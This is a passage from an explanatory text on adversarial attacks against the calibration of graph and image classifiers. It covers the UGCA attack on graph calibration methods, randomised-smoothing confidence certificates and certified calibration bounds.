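Dang and colleagues compared calibration methods on graphs by applying each one to the same kind of network and then attacking it. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) before any attack and after the full UGCA underconfidence attack. The clean values come from the paper's overconfidence experiment, so the clean and attacked models may not be identical.

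| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | CaGCN | DCGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 → 0.089 | 0.029 → 0.091 | 0.052 → 0.073 | 0.019 → 0.108 | 0.047 → 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 → 0.069 | 0.016 → 0.059 | 0.023 → 0.049 | 0.019 → 0.095 | 0.018 → 0.030 |
| PubMed | 0.055 → 0.135 | 0.042 → 0.145 | 0.010 → 0.135 | 0.130 → 0.152 | 0.055 → 0.065 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.040 → 0.082 | 0.032 → 0.086 | 0.034 → 0.113 | 0.054 → 0.058 |

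DCGC, which reweights the graph's edges, stayed close to its clean ECE on every dataset. In another test, Dang and colleagues varied the edge budget from half to twice the average number of neighbours. Temperature scaling degraded the most, while DCGC's ECE rose at first and then levelled off.

Their results favour DCGC in particular and don't support their broader conclusion that calibration methods which use the graph's structure are the key to robustness. Three other methods that use the graph, CaGCN, GATS and SimCalib, all ended with a higher ECE than temperature scaling on all four datasets.

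Dang and colleagues also varied the amount of calibration data. More data steadily helped DCGC, but temperature scaling stopped improving or got worse. They link temperature scaling's result to their theorem that more accurate models are more vulnerable, but that can't be the reason, because temperature scaling never changes a predicted class and so can't make the model more accurate.

### Is DCGC robust, or did the attack fail?

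DCGC might really protect the model, because a misleading new edge will have little effect if DCGC gives little weight to edges between unlike nodes. In the earlier biology example, adding a physics paper lowered confidence from 0.80 to 0.60. If the new edge had a weight of 0.2, confidence would fall only to 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75.

The attack's gradient might also be misleading, because DCGC may assign new weights to an added edge and to others. An attack that treats the weights as fixed would then misestimate the effect of adding an edge and choose poor edges. Obadinma and colleagues point out that hiding gradients is a weak defence, since white-box attackers can often get around it and black-box attackers don't need gradients.

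The results fit both explanations. On Cora, DCGC had an ECE of 0.0277 under the naive attack and 0.0284 under the complete attack, so the four improvements to the attack raised ECE by only 0.0007. With temperature scaling, the same improvements nearly doubled ECE. Dang and colleagues do not describe a version of UGCA adapted to DCGC.

ECE may also understate the damage. DCGC's ECE on Cora was lower after the attack than before it, which can happen when a model starts out overconfident. Average confidence would be a better guide. Random edge changes and a search based on forward passes would test the gradient explanation. If either lowered confidence much further than UGCA did, the gradient would be the problem.

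### Certified confidence

Every result so far depends on how good the attack is. An attack that raises ECE to 0.47 shows that the worst case is at least 0.47, but a small increase doesn't show that the worst case is mild. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of damage.

The usual method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and averages the results. Because nearby images have overlapping clouds of noisy copies, the average can change only gradually. If the smoothed model gives its predicted class a probability p, and the attacker moves the image by a distance of at most R, a standard bound on the new probability p̃ is

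Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ p̃ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.90 and R = σ = 0.25, the new probability must be between 0.61 and 0.99. The class can't change, since 0.61 is more than half. Kumar and co-authors developed a tighter bound in 2020 that uses the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies instead of just their average.

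Obadinma and colleagues applied this method to 100 CIFAR-100 images, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each. The lower bounds on confidence were similar for original and attacked images, though the error bars were very wide. Certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and guaranteed not to change, was 74% on the original images, 76% after the overconfidence attack and 59% after the underconfidence attack.

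This doesn't show that the certificate covers those attacks. The bound depends on the total distance an image moves, while the attack limits the change to each pixel value. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by 0.05 moves it a distance of about 19. With σ = 0.25, the standard lower bound for a confidence of 0.90 has already fallen to 0.003 at a distance of 1. The tighter bound couldn't make up for such a large difference.

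### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues examine how badly calibrated a whole set of predictions can become, which limits on individual confidence scores don't directly show. They assume that a certificate has already fixed each predicted class and bounded its confidence between l and u. An attacker within the budget therefore can't change the class, so the label constraint needs no enforcement.

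One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its worst case is easy to find, because every right prediction goes to its lower limit and every wrong one to its upper limit:

worst-case Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ (1 − l)² over right predictions + Σ u² over wrong predictions ]

where N is the number of predictions. Take ten predictions with confidence 0.90, nine of them right, and the limits of 0.61 and 0.99 from above. The Brier score is 0.09 before an attack and can't exceed about 0.23 after one. ECE starts at zero and can reach about 0.45.

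The worst case for ECE is usually harder to find because it depends on the bins. Suppose the bins have width 0.1 and an attacker can set the confidence of one correct prediction anywhere from 0.62 to 0.74 and that of one wrong prediction as high as 0.68. Confidences of 0.62 and 0.68 give the highest Brier score, but they fall in the same bin, where the errors partly cancel, so ECE is only 0.15. If the attacker instead raises the correct prediction's confidence to 0.71, it moves to the next bin and ECE rises to about 0.49, even though that confidence is more appropriate for a correct prediction.

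Finding the worst case requires choosing both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous values. They solve it approximately and call the result the approximate certified calibration error. If the solver misses the true maximum, this limit will be too low.

The earlier argument for ECE ceilings also gives a looser but guaranteed bound. ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, so it can't exceed the average of the largest possible distances for each prediction. In the two-prediction example, this bound is (0.38 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.53, not far above the 0.49 that an attacker can reach.

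Emde and colleagues also train on the worst cases they find, and report that this can improve certified calibration. Unlike ordinary attacks, these examples target the calibration of a whole group of predictions.

*CalCErt* (2026) bounds how miscalibrated a medical-image model can become under attack, with a separate bound for each confidence bin. It estimates how quickly the model's confidence can change near each input, known as a local Lipschitz constant. If confidence can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, an attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can change the confidence by at most 0.1. *CalCErt* combines these limits with the measured calibration error and an allowance for sampling error. A hospital could use the separate bounds to see whether the risk lies among the high-confidence predictions that might skip expert review. The guarantee fails if confidence changes faster than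 estimated somewhere within the attacker's reach.
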